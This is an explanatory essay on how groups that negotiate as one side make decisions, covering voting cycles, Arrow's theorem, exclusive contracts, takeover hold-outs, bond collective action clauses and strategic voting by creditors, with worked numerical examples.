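Ali and colleagues find that a deadline strengthens the proposer, who had much less power in earlier models of open-ended talks. A counterpart can also gain by adding terms, even ones it already likes, because in the standard map model preferences are almost always manipulable with three or more terms but usually not with one or two.

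If the owners require unanimity for every change, B stays in place, since Boris refuses A, Anna refuses C and everyone refuses D. But the side will also refuse many offers that most of its members want.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on the deal

Members can also reach contradictory decisions when they disagree about facts. Suppose a buyer offers to pay for the cottage over ten years. The owners agree that the deal is sound only if the buyer can keep up the payments and the sale is exempt from tax.

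| | Buyer can pay | Sale is exempt | Accept the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Boris | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. The owners accept the deal if they vote on the facts and draw the conclusion from the results, but refuse it if they vote on the deal itself. When each owner independently affirms each fact with 80 per cent probability, the two procedures give different results about one time in ten.

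Clara would have accepted the deal on her own, so the side does what one member would have done. When a decision depends on three facts, the side may do something no member would have done. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. All three think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so each opposes the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so voting on the claims separately commits them to the sacrifice anyway.

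List and Pettit prove that this difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives every member equal weight, and treats every proposition the same way.

A side can avoid contradictions by voting only on the facts, but its members may disagree about which questions count as the facts and which as the conclusion. It can also give one person the final say, which means giving up equal votes, or require larger majorities. With three propositions, such as the two facts and the deal, consistency is guaranteed if each needs the support of more than two-thirds of the members. A side of three would then need unanimity, which would leave many questions undecided.

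### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority voting failed to give the owners a consistent ranking of A, B, C and D, so we might hope to find a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn members' rankings into a group ranking and meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever the members' rankings are.
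- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always decide the group's.

The theorem shows that no fair voting rule based only on members' rankings of each pair of packages can guarantee that a side will act like one negotiator with consistent preferences. It does not imply that every side has cycles or that every group decision is arbitrary. It also does not rule out methods that use the strength of members' preferences, and a single representative with consistent preferences could use such a method.

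The *Borda count*, which Brams and colleagues suggest as one way to vote on packages, shows the effect of giving up the third condition. With four packages, each member gives 3 points to the best, 2 to the next, 1 to the next and none to the worst. B wins with 6 points, followed by A with 5, C with 4 and D with 3. But if the buyer withdraws D and the members score the remaining packages from 2 to 0, A, B and C tie with 3 points each. B won only because D was on the list, even though every member ranked D below B. A counterpart could therefore influence the result by adding or withdrawing offers it does not expect the side to accept. Ranking every package also becomes impractical as the number of terms grows.

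### Voting on the whole package

The simplest fix for the rental contract is a final vote between the complete package and no deal. The owners would unanimously reject the three changes and keep their present contract. Feld and colleagues explain that parliamentary procedure normally includes the status quo in the last vote, so a proposal can replace it only if a majority prefers the proposal.

However, a final majority vote does not protect every member. Boris and Clara could approve renting in July and vote down the other two changes. This package would pass the final vote two to one and leave Anna 3 worse off. Requiring a unanimous final vote would protect her, but it would also let each owner block any deal. Neither rule prevents the move from B to D if everyone prefers D to no deal.

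A final vote can also reject good terms along with bad ones. Suppose the agency offers a fourth change, a lower commission worth 0.5 to each owner. All four changes together are worth −0.5 to each owner, so the owners reject the package and lose the lower commission too.

The side could avoid rejecting everything by looking for the package closest to the term-by-term result that still survives a vote. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* is about finding such a package. Baharav and colleagues prove that when all members weight the terms the same way, some package matches the term-by-term result on more than half the total weight and at least ties in a vote against its opposite. This is not guaranteed when their weights differ. In the original three-change example, only packages with a single change survive.

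### Trading votes and single-peaked preferences

Members might also trade votes across terms. Anna could vote against dogs if Boris votes against renting in July. Only the furniture change would then pass, leaving Anna and Boris at +1 and Clara at −3. But Clara could offer to support renting in July again, which would raise Boris to +2 and Clara to −2. Boris would gain by breaking his agreement with Anna, so their trade is unstable unless they can enforce it.

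Miller, in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, proves that this instability is unavoidable. Any package that includes a minority's choice on some term loses to the same package with the majority's choice on that term. So only the package that follows the majority on every term could beat all others. If members can profitably trade votes to overturn that package, every package loses to some other, and majority preferences among the packages must form a cycle.

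Majority rule cannot produce cycles if the number of members is odd and they all have *single-peaked preferences*. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each member likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite in either direction. The median member's favourite then beats every other option. With three options on such a line, the middle one is never anyone's least favourite. The rankings of A, C and D break this condition because Anna likes C least, Boris likes A least and Clara likes D least, so no option can be in the middle.

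Single-peaked preferences are plausible when the members disagree about only one term, such as the moving date. With several terms, preferences can be single-peaked on each one and still produce a cycle. This happens with the rental contract, where preferences on each term are automatically single-peaked because the term has only two options. List proves a version of Arrow's theorem for this situation in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*. Limiting the negotiation to a single line of options would avoid the problem, but the side would lose the gains from trading one term for another.

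### How often these outcomes occur

If Anna, Boris and Clara each vote yes or no on every term independently and at random, and the majority decides, a package of three terms will be nobody's first choice 9 per cent of the time. Each term has four equally likely outcomes: all three agree, or Anna, Boris or Clara is the lone dissenter. With three terms, nobody gets their first choice only if each member dissents alone on a different one, which happens in 6 of 64 cases. The percentage rises to 38 with five terms and 83 with ten. Members with similar views would produce such packages less often. For everyone to prefer no deal, the members must also care strongly about the terms they lose.

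Brams and colleagues found a real example in the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters, who decided on 28 propositions in 1990. No voter chose the winning combination, which is less surprising than it sounds because there were 268 million possible combinations. Three of the propositions, all on environmental bonds, provide a better test. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6 per cent chose, while 26 per cent voted for all three and 25 per cent against all three.

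The pattern also appears in legislatures. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Brams and colleagues found mixed results in federal elections when they treated congressional districts as voters. The winning combination of parties for president, Senate and House was the most popular of eight in 1976 but only the fourth most popular in 1980. These votes don't measure how strongly people disliked the terms they opposed, so we cannot tell whether any of the packages left everyone worse off.

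Evidence of majority cycles is harder to obtain because it requires voters' full rankings of the options. Brams and colleagues discuss an 1846 vote in the House on money for a territorial settlement with Mexico. Members could approve the money, approve it with a ban on slavery in the new territory, or do nothing. In the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of their preferences, the money with the ban beat the money alone by 93 to 79, doing nothing beat the money with the ban by 107 to 65, and the money alone beat doing nothing by about 130 to 42. Riker had to infer the rankings of eight groups of members, so the cycle may not be real if those inferences are wrong.

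## What happens when members decide separately on a shared deal

The cottage owners' vote binds all three of them, but on many sides the members decide separately. Each customer signs its own contract with a supplier, each shareholder sells or keeps its own shares, and each purchasing agent places its own bid. These choices together make up the side's answer, and each one changes what the deal is worth to the other members, an effect economists call an *externality*. A single owner of all the members' stakes would bear this effect and take it into account, but separate members have no reason to.

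Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, puts many such cases into one model. A counterpart makes an offer to each member. Let x list what every member agrees to, u_i(x) be the value of that outcome to member i, and t_i be the payment from member i to the counterpart, which is negative if the counterpart pays. Member i accepts if

u_i(x) − t_i ≥ u_i(0, x_−i).

The right-hand side is what member i gets by refusing while the others accept. Unlike a single owner's fallback, each member's fallback depends on how the others answer the offer.

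The counterpart sets each payment so that the member is only just willing to accept. Its profit is then the total gain of everyone involved minus what the members would get in total by refusing. The counterpart can therefore earn more either by increasing the total gain or by making refusal worse for the members. If each acceptance harms those who refuse, the counterpart makes more deals than would maximize the total gain. If each acceptance helps those who refuse, it makes fewer than would maximize it. Segal proves both results for cases in which the total gain depends only on the total amount traded and everyone trades in the same units.

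### Three buyers and an exclusive contract

Suppose three buyers buy from the same supplier, the incumbent. A cheaper rival will enter the market if at least two buyers are free to buy from it, and each buyer would then gain 6. If the rival stays out, the incumbent earns 5 from each buyer, or 15 in total. The incumbent offers to pay buyers who sign an exclusive contract, which forbids them to buy from the rival. If two buyers sign, the rival stays out.

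A single company with all three buyers' demand would lose 18 by signing, so it would refuse any payment the incumbent could afford. Chicago school antitrust scholars concluded from this kind of argument that a seller could not profit from contracts whose only purpose was to exclude a rival.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley showed in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) that the argument can fail when the buyers decide separately. If each buyer expects the other two to sign, each also expects the rival to stay out. Refusing would gain a buyer nothing, so all three sign for almost no payment. If each expects the others to refuse, all three refuse and the rival enters. In an example with 100 customers, the rival needs to serve 15 of them, so the incumbent needs 86 signatures. If all the other customers sign, one customer's refusal doesn't let the rival enter.

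Even when buyers aren't pessimistic, the incumbent can succeed if it can offer different buyers different terms, a strategy called *divide and conquer*. It pays two buyers slightly more than 6 each and offers the third nothing. The first two are better off signing whatever anyone else does, because each can lose at most 6 by signing. The incumbent spends just over 12 to earn 15, and the third buyer loses 6 without having agreed to anything.

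Rasmusen and colleagues originally argued that an incumbent able to do this would not have to pay buyers at all, since every buyer would know that exclusion was coming. This does not follow if the incumbent makes all its offers at once, because buyers offered nothing can still all refuse, and the incumbent then has no second chance to pay them. The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected the analysis in 2000. In a reply also called *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them for the improvement and stressed that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile and exclude rivals profitably only under limited conditions.

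The incumbent can exclude the rival almost for free if it approaches the buyers one at a time and everyone sees each answer. If the first buyer refused, the incumbent would need both of the others and would be willing to pay them 12 in total, because it earns 15 if they sign. Refusing therefore would not bring in the rival, so the first buyer signs for almost nothing. The incumbent then needs only one more signature. If the second buyer refused, it would pay the third 6 to sign, so the second buyer also signs for almost nothing and the rival stays out.

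Rasmusen and colleagues give a larger example in which exclusion looks too expensive. The incumbent needs 90 of 100 customers, each of whom would lose 14, and it earns 10 per customer if it succeeds. Compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But once it has paid the first 70 customers a total of 980, that money is gone, and the remaining 30 customers are worth another 300. The incumbent would therefore be willing to pay the last 20 customers 14 each, or 280 in total. The ten customers before them know that it can succeed without them, so they sign for nothing, and then the last 20 do too. The incumbent ends with a profit of 20, while its customers have together lost 1,400 and received 980.

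### Testing exclusive contracts on people

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) tested these predictions with 198 students in Copenhagen. In each game, one student played the incumbent and two played buyers. If both buyers refused to sign, each received 500 points and the incumbent received 50. If at least one signed, the rival stayed out. Each buyer then received 165 points (335 fewer) plus any payment they had accepted, and the incumbent received 500 minus those payments. The students kept their roles for twenty rounds but played with different people each round.

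The researchers varied how the incumbent made its offers. The costs below are average payments in the rounds when exclusion succeeded.

| Offers to the two buyers | Exclusion rate | Cost to incumbent | Cost predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, made together | 53% | 286 | 0 to 450 |
| Possibly different, made together | 59% | 254 | 0 to 336 |
| One after the other, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 0 or 1 |
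| One after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 0 or 1 |

Theory predicts that exclusion will always occur in the last three versions. Allowing different offers did not by itself significantly raise the exclusion rate, but approaching the buyers in turn did. Exclusion was still far from free, because the average offer to the first buyer was over 180 points and first buyers almost never accepted 35 or less. They behaved like responders in the ultimatum game, who often refuse small offers.

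When the first buyer had refused, the incumbent usually offered the second more than 335 points, which made signing better than refusing. Second buyers still refused 25 per cent of these offers when the first offer was public and 30 per cent when it was secret. Divide and conquer also worked poorly when the incumbent made both offers together. Incumbents who tried it earned an average of 119 points, compared with 183 for those who made other offers. Most of the other offers left the buyers with a coordination problem, which they often failed to solve.

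The two buyers together earned an average of 791 points when the incumbent had to make them equal offers, and 658 when it made the offers one after the other and the first was public. A single buyer with both demands could have earned 1,000 by refusing. Exclusion would have left this buyer 670 points worse off, and the incumbent could not have made up that loss because it gained at most 450 from exclusion. However, nobody in the experiment played such a buyer, and the refusals of generous offers show that people do not always choose the larger payment.

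The effect of approaching buyers in turn may also depend on their experience. In earlier sessions by Boone and colleagues, everyone first played the version with equal offers. After that, making offers in turn raised exclusion only if the first offer was secret. The researchers suggest that buyers who had done well under equal offers expected to keep doing well.

It is less clear whether hiding simultaneous offers protects buyers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, prove that divide and conquer fails when such offers are secret, under certain assumptions about what a buyer infers from an unexpected offer. The example with three buyers suggests why. If the third buyer expects the other two to be paid and to sign, it will sign for nothing. The incumbent can then secretly drop one of the two payments, so buyers cannot count on both being made. All three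 may still sign, though, because each expects the others to. The 2008 version of Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* reports experiments in which secret offers made profitable exclusion harder. Boone and colleagues found about as much exclusion with secret offers as with public ones, and at a lower cost than when offers had to be equal.

### Shareholders who hold out

Exclusive contracts harm the buyers who do not sign, but in a takeover, each shareholder who sells can help those who keep their shares. Suppose a company's shares are worth 10 under its present managers and would be worth 15 under a bidder who wants to replace them. The bidder offers 13 per share, on condition that holders of at least half the shares accept. A sole owner choosing between 13 and 10 would sell.

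Now suppose the company has thousands of small shareholders. If the takeover succeeds, a shareholder who sold has 13 and one who did not has 15. If it fails, the bidder buys nothing and everyone still has shares worth 10. A shareholder too small to affect the outcome therefore never gains by selling. They all keep their shares, the bid fails, and each is left with 10 instead of at least 13. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan trace this reasoning to Grossman and Hart's *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1980), which used it to challenge the common belief that takeovers would discipline bad managers. The bidder could offer 15, but would then have no profit on the shares to cover the cost of the bid.

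A takeover bid can succeed at a price below what the shares would be worth after the takeover if its outcome is uncertain, according to *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*. Suppose a share is worth 15 if the takeover succeeds and 10 if it fails, and the bidder will pay 13 for every share offered in either case. Shareholders can't consistently expect certain failure, because they would then sell for more than 10 and the bid would succeed. Nor can they expect certain success, because they would keep shares worth 15 and the bid would fail. They are indifferent between selling and keeping when the chance of success is 60 per cent, since 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13.

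The problem also depends on how the shares are divided. Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus*, show that a bidder may capture much of the improvement when shareholders have large holdings. In an extreme case given by Segal, every shareholder has two shares, the bidder needs exactly half of all shares, and everyone expects each of the others to sell one. Any shareholder who refuses to sell would then defeat the bid. Even at a price of 5, a shareholder who sells one share and keeps the other, which becomes worth 15, ends up with 20, the same as two shares are worth under the present managers. The bidder could therefore take control at half the current share price. This requires precise coordination and assumes that the company's value jumps when the bidder reaches exactly half. If the value rises gradually with the bidder's stake, small shareholders go back to holding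 out.

Owners can also prevent a sale by each asking too much, as the three cottage owners did when they priced their shares separately. Suppose they place no value on keeping the cottage, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 120. A single owner would ask 60, which succeeds half the time and earns 30 on average. If each owner sets a price p for a one-third share and the others ask a total of q, the chance of a sale is (120 − p − q)/120, and the owner earns the most on average by asking p = (120 − q)/2. When all three reason this way, each asks 30. The total price is then 90, the cottage sells only a quarter of the time, and the owners together earn 22.5 on average. Each would earn more if all three asked for less, but an owner who lowers the price alone takes the entire price cut and shares the benefit of a likelier sale with the other two.

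### Agents that bid against each other

Members can do this kind of damage even when they want the same thing. Suppose a company tells two software agents, neither of which knows about the other, to buy the same machine. The machine is worth 100 to the company. The seller holds a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The only outside bidder bids 40.

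In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A lone bidder can do no better than bid its full value, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose a company values an item at 100 and the highest outside bid is 40. With one agent, the company would bid 100, pay 40 and gain 60. If two agents bid for it separately, each bids 100 and the winner pays the other's bid, so the company gains nothing. Each agent followed the best strategy for a lone bidder, but together they cost the company 60. In an auction with rising bids, they would push the price up to 100 in the same way.

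If the winner instead pays its own bid, the second agent does less harm but can still raise the price. When bidders' values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a bidder in the standard equilibrium bids half its value against one rival and two-thirds against two. If the item is worth 100 to the company and each of its agents mistakes the other for a real rival, both bid about 67 instead of 50.

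Buying at a fixed price avoids this problem but creates another, since both agents may buy a machine when the company needs only one.

### Making an offer depend on everyone

A bidder can stop shareholders from holding out by making the offer valid only if all of them accept. Any one shareholder can then block the takeover, so each compares 13 with 10, as a sole owner would. The bidder can now offer slightly more than 10 instead of 13, so the takeover goes ahead and the bidder keeps almost all of the gain.

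Segal proves that this pattern is general. A counterpart that can make each member's deal depend on every other member's answer will choose the outcome with the largest total gain and threaten anyone who refuses with the worst available alternative. For the three buyers, the largest total gain comes from letting the rival in. The incumbent could charge each buyer just under 6 to allow entry, and commit to signing up the other two if that buyer refused. Every buyer would pay, because refusing would leave it with nothing, and the incumbent would collect almost 18. Conditional offers can therefore produce an efficient outcome and still leave the members worse off than if they had negotiated as one.

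A deal that everyone must accept can also fail easily in large groups, because some people never open the letter and some replies get lost. If each shareholder has a 1 per cent chance of not responding, all of them respond 90 per cent of the time in a group of 10, 37 per cent in a group of 100, and about one time in 23,000 in a group of 1,000.

The bidder could allow for a few missing replies, but then each shareholder's answer matters less. With 1,000 shareholders, one share each and a bid of 13, selling is worthwhile only if the bidder requires at least 993 acceptances. If the bidder requires fewer, shareholders do better by keeping their shares and relying on others to sell. With a requirement of 993, the bid succeeds only about 22 per cent of the time, even if everyone who can respond agrees to sell. Segal proves that conditions of this kind stop working as the group grows, unless the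 chance of a missing reply shrinks at least as fast as the group expands.

Grossman and Hart consider a different solution, in which the company's charter lets a successful bidder exclude the remaining shareholders from part of the improvement. If the charter reduced the value of their shares from 15 to 12, a shareholder would do better to sell at 13, whether or not that decision could affect the result. This solution does not need every shareholder to respond, but a charter that allows too much exclusion could also help a bidder who would run the company badly.

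### Binding votes and equal terms

Bondholders face a similar problem to shareholders. Suppose a government owes 100 on each of its bonds and asks the holders to accept 80. If most agree, it can pay them 80 and pay the full 100 to the few who refuse. If most refuse, it defaults and every bond is worth 50. A sole bondholder would accept 80, but a small one does better by refusing and hoping the others accept.

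A *collective action clause* in the bond contract lets a large majority, such as holders of 75 per cent of the debt, change the payment terms for everyone. If the vote succeeds, holders who voted no also receive 80. Nobody can get 100 by refusing, so each holder only has to decide whether 80 for everyone is better than 50 for everyone. The vote can also succeed when some holders do not respond, unlike an offer that everyone must accept.

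Even with the clause, an investor who buys more than a quarter of a bond issue can block the vote and demand better treatment. Such a stake is cheap if the issue is small, but clauses that count votes across several issues make blocking more expensive.

A binding majority vote alone would not protect the three buyers from divide and conquer. The incumbent could offer 7 each to two of them and nothing to the third, who would be outvoted and bound by the contract. The buyers also need a rule that everyone gets the same terms. Under that rule, the incumbent could afford at most 5 each, less than the 6 each buyer would lose, so all three would vote no.

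Without the binding vote, equal terms do not reliably prevent an incumbent from excluding a rival. In one version of Boone and colleagues' experiment, incumbents had to make both buyers equal offers, and they still excluded the rival 53 per cent of the time. Each buyer could sign separately, and many signed because they feared the other would.

### Talking, side payments and a single bid

Talking can help when the members' only problem is that they do not trust one another to refuse. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, let buyers exchange messages before deciding. Communication reduced exclusion and led the incumbent to offer more when it had to make equal offers. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the incumbent could make different offers. In the 2008 version, incumbents also used divide and conquer more often against buyers who could communicate.

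This fits the theory, because messages can make a buyer confident that the others will refuse, but a buyer offered more than 6 should sign even then. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth player, the potential entrant. Messages between the entrant and the buyers also helped the buyers coordinate on letting the entrant in.

The buyers need enforceable promises to defeat divide and conquer. The incumbent can spend at most 15, so it can pay two buyers no more than 7.5 each, which is 1.5 more than each would gain from the rival's entry. The third buyer would lose 6 if the rival stayed out, so it could pay one of the others 2 to refuse, and both would be better off than if the incumbent succeeded. This works only if the third buyer learns of the offers before the others sign, and the buyer who takes the 2 cannot sign anyway.

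The company with two purchasing agents has an easier problem, because both agents serve the same owner and neither needs compensation for staying out. The company can send all bids through one channel that checks for duplicates and submits only the highest. It then enters a single bid of 100 and pays 40. Telling both agents to bid low would be worse, because they might lose to the outside rival.

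A single channel is harder to run when the agents represent different people on the same side. Suppose the machine is worth 100 to one department and 90 to another. If both bid their full values, the first department wins and pays 90. If they submit only the higher bid, it pays 40. The side saves 50, but the second department gets no machine and has no reason to reveal its value honestly unless it receives part of the saving. If its share depends on the value it reports, it may exaggerate that value. Separate companies doing the same would usually break bid-rigging laws.

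## How the counterpart changes its offer when it faces a group

A counterpart that knows how a side makes decisions can adjust its offer before anyone votes. For example, the cottage buyer who knew all three owners' reservation values offered 80 when two votes were enough and 100 when all three had to agree.

### Schelling's conjecture

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Insisting on $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that the price won't exceed $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so a seller who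 knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A negotiator who needs someone else's approval is in a similar position. In another of Schelling's examples, a board authorises an agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union leaders sometimes stir up their members before wage talks, which shows management that the members would reject a low settlement even if the leaders wanted to accept it. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* describes the "Schelling conjecture" as the idea that international negotiators benefit from hawkish constituencies at home, because they can credibly say that some deals would never win approval.

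The tactic works only if the counterpart knows about the constraint and believes it. If the buyer of the cottage thinks two votes are enough, they offer 80, Clara refuses, and the owners lose a sale at 100 that everyone would have accepted. The counterpart must also be unable to remove the constraint. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if they refuse, which would leave them with nothing.

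Both parties can also commit to incompatible prices. If the buyer posts a binding letter offering $16,000 while the seller posts one demanding $19,000, there is no sale. Similarly, in the model in *Union leaders as experts* (2010), union members gain bargaining power by electing militant leaders, even though the leaders have no real authority. Doing so can lead to strikes.

### A better offer or a better chance of a deal

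When the buyer does not know the owners' reservation values, a stricter voting rule has a cost as well as a benefit. Suppose the buyer would pay up to v and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of x, which the side accepts with probability A(x). The buyer's average gain is

(v − x) A(x).

If the buyer offers one euro more, the side is more likely to accept, but the buyer pays an extra euro whenever it does. These effects balance when

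A′(x) / A(x) = 1 / (v − x),

where A′(x) is the rate at which the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. A stricter rule lowers A(x), but it usually increases A′(x)/A(x), the proportional benefit of offering more. The buyer therefore offers more, and the deal may still be less likely.

We can calculate both effects for owners whose reservation values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between €60,000 and €100,000. In the table, the buyer would pay up to €100,000 and chooses the most profitable offer. An owner's gain is the price minus their reservation value, or zero if there is no sale.

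| Side | Buyer's offer | Chance of a sale | Average gain per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | €80,000 | 50% | €5,000 |
| Three owners, unanimity to reject | €74,800 | 75% | −€2,000 |
| Three owners, majority | €83,100 | 62% | €4,300 |
| Three owners, unanimity to accept | €90,000 | 42% | €6,300 |

Requiring unanimity to accept gives the owners the highest average gain, even though more than half of the sales fail. The other two voting rules can force an owner to sell at a loss, which lowers the average.

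Unanimity is less attractive to owners when the buyer cannot pay as much. With a limit of €90,000, the buyer offers €75,000 to a single owner and €82,500 to three owners who must all agree. Having three owners instead of one lowers the chance of a sale from 38 to 18 per cent and an owner's average gain from €2,800 to €2,000. The buyer's limit must be above about €95,600 for an owner to do better as one of three with a veto than as the only owner.

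In *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, Haller and Holden (1997) find the same trade-off when an agent bargains for a large group that must approve the result. Requiring more than a simple majority can win the group a larger share, but a minority may then block a deal that would have benefited the group.

### Asking what follows if your vote decides

The owners in these examples want different prices. Members of a group may also want the same thing but have different information about whether an offer provides it. Suppose a firm's owner cannot repay its creditors and offers them a share of the firm in place of the debt. If they refuse, they close the firm and get 100 in total, and the owner gets nothing. If they accept, the firm is worth 100 or 200, with equal probability. Each creditor has some private information about which value is more likely.

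A creditor's vote matters only when it changes the result, so a careful creditor considers what must be true for that to happen. This is called *strategic voting*. Suppose eleven creditors must all agree. Each is twice as likely to get good news if the firm is worth 200 as if it is worth 100, and the reverse holds for bad news. A creditor with bad news puts the odds of 200 against 100 at one to two. But this creditor's vote decides the result only if the other ten all vote yes. If they do so only when they have good news, the odds become 512 to one in favour of 200. The creditor should therefore ignore the bad news and vote yes.

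The other ten creditors can reason in the same way. If they also vote yes despite bad news, their votes reveal little about the firm, which is why unanimity pools information badly. Under majority rule, a vote decides the result only when the other votes are almost evenly split, so a creditor has more reason to follow their own news. With many creditors, the number of yes votes then reveals almost perfectly what the firm is worth.

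Earlier researchers had concluded from this that unanimity makes voters worse off. Bond and Eraslan (2010), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, show that the conclusion depends on assuming voters face the same offer under every rule. When a counterpart chooses the offer, the voters' mistakes can force it to offer more.

### What the owner offers the creditors

Suppose many creditors decide by majority rule. They respond as if they knew the firm's value, so the owner has two sensible choices. Offering half the firm, or a tiny amount more, succeeds only when the firm is worth 200, and then leaves the owner with 100. Offering the whole firm always succeeds but leaves the owner with nothing, so the owner offers half. The creditors get 100 whether they accept half of 200 or close the firm.

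Bond and Eraslan assume that the worst news a creditor can receive is twice as likely when the firm is worth 100 as when it is worth 200. If all creditors must agree, their formula for large groups implies that an offer of a share x of the firm, with x between one half and three quarters, succeeds with probability p = (x − ½)/(1 − x) if the firm is worth 200, and with probability p² if it is worth 100.

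| Share offered | Majority, firm worth 200 | Majority, firm worth 100 | Unanimity, firm worth 200 | Unanimity, firm worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 44% |
| 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Under unanimity, the creditors often refuse low offers that they should accept. They also accept high offers that they should refuse. If the firm is worth 100, a 75 per cent share is less than they would get by closing it. But a creditor with the worst possible news expects the firm to be worth about 133, so that share would be worth about 100. If everyone else always votes yes at that share, their votes provide no further information, and this creditor has no reason to refuse.

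The owner earns about 11 on average by offering 60 per cent, 27 by offering 70 per cent and 37.5 by offering 75 per cent, so 75 per cent is the best choice. The creditors then receive 112.5 on average, compared with 100 under majority rule. The owner offers more only because the creditors make mistakes, but they still gain. Bond and Eraslan prove that, when members share the same interests, a higher offer makes them better off even after accounting for how it changes their mistakes.

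The advantage reverses in a case from *Bargaining collectively* (2005), an early draft of the article, where the firm is worth either 150 or 200. Under majority rule, an offer of half succeeds only when the firm is worth 200 and earns the owner 50 on average, while an offer of two thirds always succeeds and earns about 58. The owner therefore offers two thirds, and the creditors receive about 117. Under unanimity, with the same assumption about the worst news, an offer of 60 per cent always succeeds and is the owner's best choice, so the creditors receive only 105.

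The creditors need to know a lot about the owner's options to choose the better rule. If the firm's lower possible value is just under 141, the owner offers half to a group that decides by majority, and the creditors receive 100. If it is just over 141, the owner prefers an offer that is certain to be accepted, and the creditors receive about 121.

### When both parties prefer unanimity

The owner loses from unanimity in the first creditor example, but the owner and the creditors can both gain from it if liquidation destroys something valuable. In a later version, Bond and Eraslan assume that running the firm is worth 120 to the owner, on top of any share of its cash. If the creditors close the firm, the owner takes another option instead. The firm's cash flow is again either 100 or 200.

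Suppose the owner's other option is worth 60. Under majority rule, the owner offers half, and the creditors close the firm whenever its cash flow is 100, so the owner averages 140 and the creditors 100. Under unanimity, the owner offers 75 per cent and always keeps the firm, which raises the averages to 157.5 for the owner and 112.5 for the creditors. Both parties prefer unanimity whenever the owner's other option is worth between 20 and 95.

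If the other option is worth less than 20, the owner is desperate enough to offer a majority group the entire cash flow. The creditors then average 150 under majority rule and 37.5 less under unanimity. A strict rule can therefore leave the group worse off when the counterpart badly needs a deal and would have paid generously anyway.

### What the creditor result depends on

The results describe large groups, but Bond and Eraslan's simulations suggest that they often hold with only ten members. It matters more that the members want nearly the same thing. If a few creditors would refuse almost any offer, a large group will almost never reach unanimous agreement, however much the others learn from their news.

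Since 1939, American law has required every holder's consent to restructure many corporate bonds, but governments have moved towards majority votes for their own bonds. According to *The Aggregation Dilemma*, major emerging-market governments include collective action clauses, which allow such votes, in their international bonds, and euro-area governments have also used majority clauses since 2013. The case for unanimity in the example does not apply when an investor buys bonds in order to hold out, because that investor's interests differ from those of the other creditors.

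The creditors must also vote without sharing their news. If they could talk honestly first, they would learn what the firm was worth, and the owner could go back to offering half. So before the offer arrives, they would like to commit to not talking, but once it has arrived they would rather talk, because the offer can no longer change and better information can only help them.

Strategic voters may also all refuse even an excellent offer, because if every creditor expects the others to refuse, one yes vote won't change the result. Bond and Eraslan assume that this does not happen when there is an equilibrium in which votes depend on the members' news.

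Proposers in the Mexico City experiment offered more when all responders had to agree, but the experiment does not test this explanation. Its responders knew exactly what each offer was worth, so they had no private information to pool.

*Get Rid of Unanimity*, by Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, proposes majority rule with veto power to pool information while still protecting each member. This is attractive when the proposal is fixed, but the creditor example suggests that better pooling can lead to a worse offer when a counterpart chooses the offer.

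### Members who hold out for the next offer

A member who can block a deal may refuse it even when it is better than no deal, if refusing is likely to bring a better offer. Many earlier models of treaty approval left out this possibility. In them, the legislature or other *ratifier* always faced a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it had no effect on a deal it preferred to the status quo. In Humphreys's model, the two negotiators instead take turns making offers until they reach a deal that the ratifier also approves.

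Suppose two negotiators divide 100, and each values money in the next round at 90 per cent of the same amount now. The first negotiator, who makes the opening offer, gives the second about 47. Now suppose the second negotiator needs approval from a ratifier who receives a small fraction of the second negotiator's share and is more patient, valuing money in the next round at 99 per cent. By Humphreys's formula, the first negotiator must now offer about 91, the same as if bargaining with the ratifier directly. The second negotiator can therefore gain a great deal by promising a patient ratifier a small cut.

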